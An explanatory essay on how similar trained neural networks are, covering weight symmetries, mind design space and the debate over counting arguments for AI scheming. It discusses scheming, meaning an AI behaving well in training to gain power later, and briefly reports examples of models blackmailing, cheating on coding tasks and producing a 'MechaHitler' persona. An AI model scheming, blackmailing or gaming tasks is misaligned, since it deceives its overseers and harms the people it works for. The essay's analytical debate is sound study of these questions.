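# How similar trained neural networks are, and how wide the space of possible AI minds is

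## What is being compared when two AI minds are called similar?

Two AI minds can be compared by their inner workings, their outputs or their aims. Some writers argue that possible minds vary so widely that two AI systems could have less in common than a human and a plant. Others reply that real systems come from a few training methods and much the same data, and so fill only a small part of that range. "Mind" here loosely means any system that takes in information and produces intelligent behaviour, whether or not it has experiences.

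Two AI systems can give the same output for every input even though nearly all the numbers stored inside them differ. They can also process their inputs identically up to the last step and then give different answers. Anyone who reports that two systems are similar should therefore say what they compared.

### Networks and how developers train them

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines a neural network as a model made of layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by biological neurons, that learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections between the nodes.

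Each node, or unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule, called ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The list of activations that an input produces in a hidden layer is the network's representation of that input. In a network for images, the early layers might respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to faces or whole objects.

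Weights and activations are easy to confuse. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer, and which units connect to which. Most leading systems use an architecture called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of an input that matter most to the task. The architecture doesn't specify the values of the weights, which are set by training. Developers choose the examples to train on (the training data) and a formula for how bad an output is (the training objective). A language model's objective usually measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text. An algorithm then changes the weights a little at a time to reduce this number, called the loss.

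Before training starts, developers set a network's weights to random values. They usually shuffle the order of the training examples too. The seed refers to both of these random choices. Two training runs that differ only in the seed are the closest thing in this field to a repeated experiment, and they matter a good deal for judging how alike networks are.

Developers train large AI systems in stages. In pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune the resulting base model by training it further on narrower data, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Two products fine-tuned from the same base model start from the same weights, which may be the only reason they are similar. Their similarity is therefore much weaker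 evidence about training in general than similarity between two networks that started from separate random weights.

### Weights, functions, representations and behaviour

A network small enough to work out by hand can show how two networks match in one respect and differ in another. The example used here takes a single number x as input and has two hidden units, A and B. Unit A's activation is 2x and unit B's is x − 3, with negative results replaced by zero. The output is 3A − 5B. For an input of 4, A is 8 and B is 1, so the output is 24 − 5 = 19.

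Now list the two units in the opposite order, and let each keep its own incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. The list of weights is different. The output is still 19, and it is unchanged for every other input as well, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general case. A hidden layer of N units contributes the sum

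a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N),

where w stands for a unit's incoming weights, b for its bias, σ for the fixed rule and a for its outgoing weights. Any reordering of the terms gives the same total.

The units in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in 1000! ways (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), or about 4 × 10^2567, and the resulting weight settings all compute the same function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits 1990 work by Hecht-Nielsen with the observation that these counts multiply across hidden layers, so two layers of 1,000 units allow about 1.6 × 10^5135 orderings. In transformers, one can also reorder the parallel attention mechanisms within a layer, called heads, without changing the function, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), sparsity and some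 kinds of shortcut connection between layers remove this freedom to reorder.

Rescaling produces even more duplicates than reordering does. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output, so there are infinitely many such duplicates. For some architectures, mathematicians have shown that the list of ways to produce duplicates is complete. Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two networks that use the smooth activation function tanh and compute the same function must have the same weights up to reordering and flips of sign. ReLU networks can have further duplicates that neither reordering nor rescaling explains. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls the weights "an imperfect proxy" for the function. Comparing two networks' raw weights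 entry by entry therefore shows very little unless someone first works out which units correspond.

A network's function is the mapping from every input it could receive to the output it would give. If two networks compute the same function, no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Large networks have far too many possible inputs for anyone to confirm this by testing, but people can check whether the networks behave the same way on the inputs they test.

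The gap between the two is easy to see in the small network. Suppose a second copy has one weight changed, so that its output is three times A *plus a hundred* times B. Unit B has an activation of zero for every input up to 3, so a test using only those inputs would find no difference between the networks. At an input of 4, the original gives 19 and the copy gives 124. Zhao and colleagues formally distinguish changes to the weights that preserve the output on all data from changes that preserve it only on a particular set. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that close agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

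Equal test scores are even weaker evidence of similarity. Two image classifiers that each score 80% on a test may get entirely different pictures wrong, and so disagree on 40% of the test.

The original network and its altered copy have the same hidden activations for every input, because the change came after the hidden layer. So the two networks have identical representations but compute different functions.

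The rescaling trick can also produce the reverse. Each input's pair of activations can be treated as a point in a plane. In the original network, the inputs 1, 3 and 4 land at (2, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 1). The input 3 is about 2.2 from the input 4 and 4 from the input 1, so its nearer neighbour is 4. Multiplying unit B's incoming weight and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves every output unchanged, but it moves the input 4 to (8, 100), so the nearer neighbour of 3 is now 1. This is a problem for inferring the inner arrangement from the function alone, since many comparisons of networks are based on which inputs lie close together inside each one.

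Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a much more general result for two-layer linear networks, a simple class with no rule like ReLU between the layers. If W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in the two layers, an input x produces the hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible table, changes the hidden activations to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because Q and its inverse cancel. Braun and colleagues go beyond this textbook result and write down every setting of the weights that performs a task as well as such a network can. These solutions allow nearly arbitrary hidden representations. In one demonstration, the task is to place items in a hierarchy of categories, and the chosen solution does this perfectly well while arranging the items' hidden activations in the shape of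 an elephant.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, do not imply similar representations.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats two representations as similar according to how well one can reconstruct the original input from them, and derives from this that similar representations guarantee similar functions. This is compatible with Braun's result, because the guarantee covers what can be worked out from a representation, not what a network does with it. The small network and its altered copy have the same hidden activations, so anything one could work out from the first network's hidden layer one could also work out from the second's, but the two networks use those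 activations differently.

### Possible, reachable and built

A claim about similarity also needs to specify which minds it covers. "AI minds" might mean every mind that could exist. Zack_M_Davis and Vladimir_Nesov (2009), in *Mind Design Space*, call this set "the configuration space of possible minds", and it includes minds that nobody could or would build. A much narrower set contains the reachable networks, which are those that a given training procedure, data set and architecture would produce in practice. The set of systems that people have built so far is narrower still.

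The elephant belongs to the first of these sets. Braun's proof covers all optimal solutions, regardless of how they are reached, so it shows that such a network is possible but not that training is likely to produce one. If one keeps only the solutions with the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares), the elephants disappear, because the training data then fix how similar every pair of inputs is in the hidden layer. Whether ordinary training favours such solutions depends on the training procedure, so it can't be determined by surveying the full set.

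You can't tell from the size of a set which members a process is likely to pick. For example, there are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so each would have a 0.01% share if people chose evenly. Julian Fell and Teresa Tan analysed 29 million leaked PINs for ABC News, the Australian broadcaster (FlowingData, *using the same four digit pin as others*, 2025). According to their article, reprinted by NZCity as *Almost one in 10 people use the same four-digit PIN* (2025), 1234 accounts for 9.0% of the codes, or 900 times its even share. A thief with five guesses has about a one-in-eight chance of getting in, compared with one in 2,000 if the codes were evenly spread. The data probably contain duplicates, according to the article, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but duplicates would have to favour 1234 enormously to explain so large an excess.

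People favor some PINs over others, but a machine that drew PINs at random would use all 10,000 codes about equally often. We therefore can't infer how similar trained networks will be from the vastness of mind design space or from people's PIN habits, and have to study the process that produces the networks. Counting weight settings is a particularly poor substitute, because 4 × 10^2567 of them can compute the same function.

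Applying a conclusion about one population to another takes further argument. Which networks training can reach depends on the recipe, and a new objective or kind of data could make different ones reachable. The systems built so far are a small and unrepresentative sample, since companies often copy one another's methods and fine-tune one another's base models. Similarity among these systems would be some evidence about what current recipes produce, but very little about what minds are possible.

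The evidence on how similar networks are comes in several kinds, and they concern different levels.

| Kind of evidence | Level it concerns |
|---|---|
| Matching up the units of two networks, then comparing or averaging their weights | Weights |
| Counting how often random or trained weights give each pattern of answers on a fixed set of inputs | Behaviour on those inputs, as a stand-in for the function |
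| Similarity scores computed from activations | Representations |
| Joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another | Representations, judged by how the joined network behaves |
| Comparing the features that researchers extract from activations | Representations |
| Comparing a network's activations with recordings from human brains | Representations |
| Comparing answers and mistakes, between models or between models and people | Behaviour |

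Researchers can choose which networks to compare independently of the level at which they compare them. They can train the same architecture from many seeds to learn about the networks that training recipe can produce, or compare the models that companies have released to learn about what people have built.

Goals do not fit neatly into the table. If a network has a goal, the goal shows in what the network does across many situations, including ones nobody has tested. It is therefore a feature of the function, and people have to infer it from behaviour or representations. Both kinds of inference need care, because the small network and its altered copy share every hidden activation and give the same output for every input up to 3, but give different outputs at 4.

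## Why do some argue that AI minds could differ enormously, and what is the reply?

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", and later writers on AI took up both the phrase and the idea of mapping such a space. Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman began by noting that adults differ from infants, chimpanzees from mice, and all of them from machines. Even identical computers can behave very differently when they run different programs.

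Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have many divisions and many extremes, with devices as simple as thermostats near one of them. He didn't think that a single boundary separates things with minds from things without, or that minds lie along a smooth scale. He planned to classify what different systems can do, including internal abilities such as recognising a face, and then to explain which mechanisms make those abilities possible. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the animal minds on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, the kinds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every AI that people might build.

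None of this shows how much minds differ. Sloman wanted people to find that out by comparing systems in detail, but some later writers have tried to infer it from the size of the space of possible minds alone.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a program that shows intelligence when run. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose favourite number is N, then a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and so on. In another proof, he makes a mind pause for one nanosecond after every step of its computation, then makes a second version that pauses for two, and so on. He concludes that the differences between human minds are trivial compared with the infinite range of possible minds.

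His proofs don't support that conclusion, because the number of possible minds doesn't measure how much they differ. Minds that differ only in their favourite number are about as alike as minds can be, yet there are infinitely many of them. Any finite group is a negligible share of an infinite set, however similar the set's members are.

### A dot on a very large map

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for wide differences in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He starts with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has hardly changed in two billion years. Evolution preserves a gene once many others depend on it, because a mutation in it tends to break them. A person and a petunia share machinery because they share ancestors. AI designs need not have any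 such inheritance, so two of them, Yudkowsky writes, "might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia".

Yudkowsky then asks the reader to picture a map of possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. A region around the dot contains beings who may be much smarter than us but whom we would still recognise as people. A wider region around that contains everything such beings might grow into, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds. He concludes that "AI", unlike "human", doesn't name a natural kind, and compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

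The last step in the argument is to count the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A bit is one choice between 0 and 1, so a trillion bits allow 2^1,000,000,000,000 combinations, a number with about 301 billion digits. Yudkowsky reckons that a claim that all of these minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them does it has just as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

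Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument using a billion binary design choices, and adds that people can still reason about what *most* minds would be like. If most designs have a property people dislike, people may be able to find an unusual design that lacks it.

Yudkowsky's argument is right as a warning about the word "all", because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim and a larger set leaves more room for one. But the chances of a counterexample are not independent. Mathematicians have proved that no program can correctly work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If minds are programs, this limit applies to every possible mind, however many there are. Yudkowsky allows for such limits, since he claims only that for almost any *logically consistent* property, some possible mind has it.

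The count is also an upper limit. Most strings of a trillion bits presumably don't specify a mind, and many of those that do will specify the same mind as another string, as with networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

We can't infer what the next AI system will probably be like from the range of possible minds, just as we can't infer which PINs people choose from the number of possible PINs. Yudkowsky himself advises people to discuss what a mind's particular makeup causes to happen.

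The petunia comparison also depends on the level of comparison. A person and a petunia have similar molecular machinery but behave almost nothing alike. Two language models that answer the same question in fluent English behave far more alike than that, whatever goes on inside them. This does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, because he was writing about designs and said only that they "might" be so different.

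### The reply from how people build AI

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that it is misleading to picture the possible minds as a great sphere with humans in one corner. Part of his argument is geometrical. A grey-scale photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness. Nearly every point in that space is static, and the points that look like photographs lie on thin, curved sheets called manifolds. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. For example, a thread strung across a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one.

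Pope expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to form a sparse tangle of strands in the space of possible minds, with huge gaps between the strands. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers.

Pope also infers from the results of AI engineering that few learning processes do well at language. Researchers had tried many ways of getting good performance out of computers, such as evolving networks by simulated natural selection, training networks to train other networks, and letting networks edit their own weights. Most worked poorly. The best AI systems, and in Pope's view the human brain as well, learn a model of the world mostly by predicting parts of their own input, then use a smaller amount of learning from reward to direct behaviour. He points out that the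 engineers were looking for whatever did well at language and mostly weren't trying to copy the brain.

He adds that few data sets are large enough to train a powerful system. Most consist of text that people wrote, much of it from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Pope therefore expects future AI systems to resemble humans more than their learning processes alone would suggest. He also expects the systems to differ from one another more because of their data than because of details of architecture or training. He expects human minds to be fairly spread out among them, because people's life experiences vary so much.

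The geometry is weaker evidence that AI minds must be similar than it seems. A low intrinsic dimension means that minds can vary in few independent ways, but it doesn't limit how far they vary in each, just as a thin thread can stretch across a room. It also leaves room for many different minds, since even 40 yes-or-no choices allow more than a trillion combinations. And if all the solutions near one random starting point lie on a thin sheet, training from another starting point might still lead to a different sheet far away.

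Pope's points about learning processes and data are stronger because they concern what people do, but they are also more likely to become outdated. A list of methods that had failed by 2023 is good evidence about which systems people were likely to build next, but weaker evidence about how many methods could ever work. If developers trained a system mainly on something other than human text, we would need a new argument for expecting it to resemble humans. So Pope's reply, if it is right, describes the networks that people can reach with current methods, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument about what is possible.

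### Can one predict training by counting?

The two sides conflict when someone uses the number of possible minds to predict what training will produce. The reasoning is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Its most disputed use concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. According to the strict version in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well during training, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score as highly. The high-scoring models would therefore include more schemers than non-schemers, so one should expect training to select a schemer.

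In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody. They use the same reasoning to conclude that neural networks only memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, which researchers know is false.

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits, from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022). Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million possible pairs. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers to each pair. A function assigns one answer to every pair, which gives

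19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

possible functions. Only one of them is addition. The researchers trained the network on 992 pairs. A function that gets those right can still give any answer at all to the other 99,999,008, which leaves about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions with a perfect training score.

If training picked one of these functions at random, the function would have a one in 19,999 chance of being right on each unseen pair, so it would get about 5,000 of the 100 million right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions would get more than half right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. By a rough calculation, the share is one in 10^185,000,000. Yet they report that the trained networks do generalise to unseen pairs.

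Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that real networks can compute the bad functions. Goldstein's team changed the training objective to reward a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks scored nearly perfectly on the training examples but below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same task gave 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good one in their weights. Like the network whose hidden activations form an elephant, they are possible, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

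Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome the same probability when one has no reason to favour any of them. The answer this rule gives depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. All three methods treat their options evenly. Like "a random chord", "a random goal"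 has no definite meaning until someone describes how to pick one.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used counting to estimate the risk of scheming, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he argued that one should count algorithms, the different ways of computing a function. His example is a set of data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs compute that line, because one can take the shortest and add any amount of junk that has no effect, and a shorter program leaves more room for junk. Counting functions would treat the line as a single option, alongside countless functions that memorise the points and do anything elsewhere.

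The addition task shows how much this changes. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2^−L. A program that memorises has to contain the 992 training answers. Picking one answer out of 19,999 takes about 14.3 bits, so the list takes about 14,200 bits. The program can do anything with the unseen pairs, but those 14,200 bits must all be right. If a program for addition took 1,000 bits, a figure chosen purely for illustration, coin flips would be about 2^13,200 times as likely to produce a program that adds as one that stores the list. Counting programs therefore predicts that the learner will generalise, and the parody fails against this version of the argument.

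This doesn't show that the original argument works. Belrose and Pope see no reason to think that results about idealised programs carry over to neural networks, which learn by a very different procedure. One must also still choose what to count, as in Bertrand's paradox, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith raises this problem himself and prefers to ask how many of a network's own weights an algorithm takes up. For real networks, the most relevant count would be the number of weight settings that ordinary training could reach, which can't be worked out by thinking about goals in the abstract. Experimenters have measured how strongly networks favour simple functions, and their results are more direct evidence on the question than either side's thought experiments.

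Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict argument, but he argues more loosely that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument could be made about models memorising their training data, and would be just as wrong.

Carlsmith replied that the failure of counting to predict memorisation is evidence against scheming only if whatever steers training away from memorising also steers it away from scheming. He gives the example of a man called Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Then you learn that the week before, in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses,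 Bob played golf. Counting the options would have led you to guess the cinema, but that mistake hardly changes what you should think about the restaurant.

This is the best reply to the parody, because it makes clear what the critics would need to show. Simplicity bias, a preference for functions with a short description, is the obvious candidate for what steers training away from memorising, but it is unclear which side it helps. A schemer can have almost any goal, so training could give it a very simple one, though Carlsmith thinks this would save very little. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, about a thousand trillion, that could serve as goals. Then 50 bits are enough to specify any one of them. If each bit takes one weight, choosing the simplest goal over a typical one saves at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the weights in a trillion-weight model.

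How much 50 bits matters, however, depends on how training favours simplicity. If training favours it because spare weights are useful for other things, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, then 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. In the coin-flipping picture, 50 extra bits make a program about a thousand trillion times less likely. The same estimate can therefore make scheming look only slightly or overwhelmingly favoured, depending on which picture is closer to real training.

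The 2026 post drew a similar dispute. One commenter argued that some of the possible weight settings of a gigantic language model would presumably make it superintelligent, but only a tiny fraction of those would make it friendly to people. The author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue, yet evolution produces legs again and again. Still, the author disagrees with Belrose and Pope's claim that counting provides *no* evidence. The author thinks it provides some, but less the further the count is from how people really train these systems. That seems about right, because a count can be a starting guess for someone who knows nothing about the process, and people know a fair amount about how they train networks.

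### The argument since 2025

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This goes well beyond the earlier warning about universal claims, because it is a claim about what training is likely to produce. They argue mainly by analogy with evolution. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow huge tails, and they think it is just as hard to predict what training will make an AI want.

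Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the analogy between evolution and training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that evolution can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every weight in a network directly, so it is more like what happens in a brain as a person learns. Someone raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will, fairly predictably, think so too.

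In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as signs that AI systems have alien drives. These include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Anthropic model regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human, noting that Hitler was a real person.

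The examples are weak evidence for either side. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that an AI's friendly talk reveals little about its internal state, because developers trained it on human text and then trained it further until it talked that way. But human text also contains plenty of blackmail, cheating and antisemitism. If imitation can explain the friendly behaviour, it can also explain much of the unfriendly behaviour, and neither shows what drives the system. For the same reason, the critics can't infer human drives from human-sounding outputs.

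Yudkowsky and Soares also make a counting argument in the supplement. They write that many possible goals could lead an AI to act nicely, and that most of them would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard enough. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many possible motives would explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that one seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is a fair objection to counting motives. It helps less in judging AI systems, because we trust the coworker based on long experience with people, and we have only a few years' experience with systems like these.

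A reader of the essay complained that the dispute over alien preferences was a distraction, because humans want different things from one another and a single human who became superintelligent could be a disaster for everyone else. If so, Yudkowsky could be right to fear AI systems even if Pope is right that they will resemble people.

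## Which networks does training actually find?

Neither side in the dispute over counting had a count of how many weight settings produce each function. For a small enough network, researchers can estimate this by drawing random weights many times and recording which function each draw produces.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, with about 2,000 weights and biases in total, and the team checked that it could express almost all of these functions.

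They drew as many as 10 billion settings of the weights, and some functions came up repeatedly. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be about one in seven billion billion. When the team ranked the functions from most to least common, the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. If the pattern holds all the way down the list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only the first ten or so of those orders, and the rest is extrapolation.

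The common functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 answers compress well. The rough reason is that a large negative bias on the output unit gives the function "always 0" regardless of most of the other weights, whereas a list with no pattern requires many weights to fall within narrow ranges.

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the result with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a broad class of input-output maps:

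P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the length in bits of the shortest description of f. No program can compute the exact length for every function, so researchers estimate it with a compression method. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum probability, and 20 extra bits reduce it about a millionfold.

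The bound sets only an upper limit on how likely a function is, so complex functions can't be common, but a simple function could still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, only what form a bias would take, so the evidence for the bias has to come from experiments like this one. The team also tested a four-layer image network on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and again found that the more likely ways of labelling the pictures were simpler.

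### Random weights and trained weights

Developers mostly train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which lowers the loss using a small batch of examples at a time. They don't draw random weights until some work, so the behavior of randomly drawn networks is relevant only if SGD tends to find similar ones.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes a direct test. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each one when it got every training example right, and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a set of test inputs. They could then compare these frequencies with those of random networks that happen to fit the same training examples. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) reports that the two sets of frequencies agree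 to a first approximation.

Mingard and colleagues then deliberately weakened the simplicity bias. They again used functions of seven inputs, training networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and testing them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions (2^64) fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them with equal probability did no better than guessing. They compared two sets of networks with tanh units, one with starting weights drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 8. The larger standard deviation makes the functions more erratic, which weakens the bias. Both sets fitted the training examples perfectly, but the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on the test when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both did badly. This is stronger evidence than the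 correlation alone, because the experimenters changed the bias and saw the performance change with it.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function halves at the same rate, complex functions are more likely in total than simple ones. In the networks with the stronger bias, the drop in probability nearly offset the growth in number.

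Simplicity bias explains why training avoids most of the functions that fit the data, but it doesn't narrow them down to one. When Mingard and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the same examples from different starting weights, they got many different functions.

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein drew random weights until they got networks that fitted the training set. These networks did worse on new examples than ones trained with SGD, but the method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used more data and a different technique, and found that typical solutions often did as well as SGD's, or better.

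Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They borrowed a method from physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test scores, without listing them all. They trained networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images of handwritten digits or clothing. SGD's advantage over a random draw generally shrank as the training set grew, which fits both earlier results. However, 600 images is still very few, and practical networks rarely restrict their weights to two values.

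### Bad solutions next to good ones

The deliberately bad networks that Belrose and Pope cited against counting arguments come from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019). Huang and colleagues trained them with the usual penalty for wrong answers on the training set, plus a penalty for right answers on a "poison set" of other examples from the same source.

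In their best-known experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a network normally to classify points arranged in a spiral, saving its weights after every tenth pass through the data. They then trained each saved copy on the poisoned objective, and each time they found a bad solution close by. They also trained two networks with the same architecture and starting weights to read digits in photographs of house numbers. Both got 100% on the training images, but on new images the normal network got 97.1% right and the poisoned one 28.2%.

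So the bad solutions are close enough for training to reach, and SGD finds them easily once the objective rewards them. We still need to explain why it doesn't find them otherwise.

Huang and colleagues explain this by the volume of the basin around each solution. They defined the basin as the nearby weight settings with a loss below 0.1, and estimated its volume by measuring how far it extended in 3,000 random directions. In the house-number task, the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones. Small differences in width can produce such a gap because they compound across dimensions. With 270,000 weights, about as many as one of their image networks had, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. A search that isn't biased toward either kind of solution will almost certainly end up in one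 of the larger basins.

The choice of optimiser seemed to matter much less. The team trained another image network with 13 methods, two of which didn't use gradients, and each time the network generalised far better than a linear model that could also fit the training data. But they admit they don't know the right definition of volume, since one can rescale a network's weights without changing its function.

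A large basin needn't contain the solution a person would find obvious. Huang and colleagues trained networks to separate rings of red and blue dots. When the gap between the rings was wide, the network drew a circle between them. When the gap was very narrow, a circle would still have worked, but it would have passed so close to the dots that slightly changing the weights would have misclassified some. Networks trained from two different seeds instead drew boundaries that picked out the red dots and stayed well away from the blue ones.

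Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) show in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a large basin needn't contain a good solution either. They repeated the poisoning experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and again found that poisoned solutions had smaller basins. They then compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network that has learned all 60,000 digits also fits any 600 of them, so it is a solution to the 600-digit problem. It is far better than the solution found by training on only 600 digits, but its basin in that problem is much smaller, which would explain why training misses it. Adding data shrinks nearly all the basins, but those of poor solutions shrink faster, until the basins of better solutions are relatively large.

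A basin's volume therefore predicts what training finds better than it predicts what generalises well, though it predicts both imperfectly. Fan and colleagues found cases, on a spiral task and on arithmetic with remainders, in which training settled in a smaller basin than that of a solution learned from more data. They suggest that many small basins of the same kind may together take up more volume than a few larger ones.

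### The odds of drawing a trained network at random

Nobody can list the functions a language model could compute, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did for networks with seven inputs, but researchers can estimate how much of the space of possible weights behaves almost the same as one trained model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights and move outwards in random directions until the model's predictions change by more than a small fixed amount. They then estimate the probability that random starting weights would fall inside that region.

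For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, roughly the chance of guessing one particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. This counts only settings near the trained weights. Including the equivalent settings that come from reordering units would barely raise the probability. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,567 orderings, which would reduce the exponent from 360,000,000 to 359,997,433.

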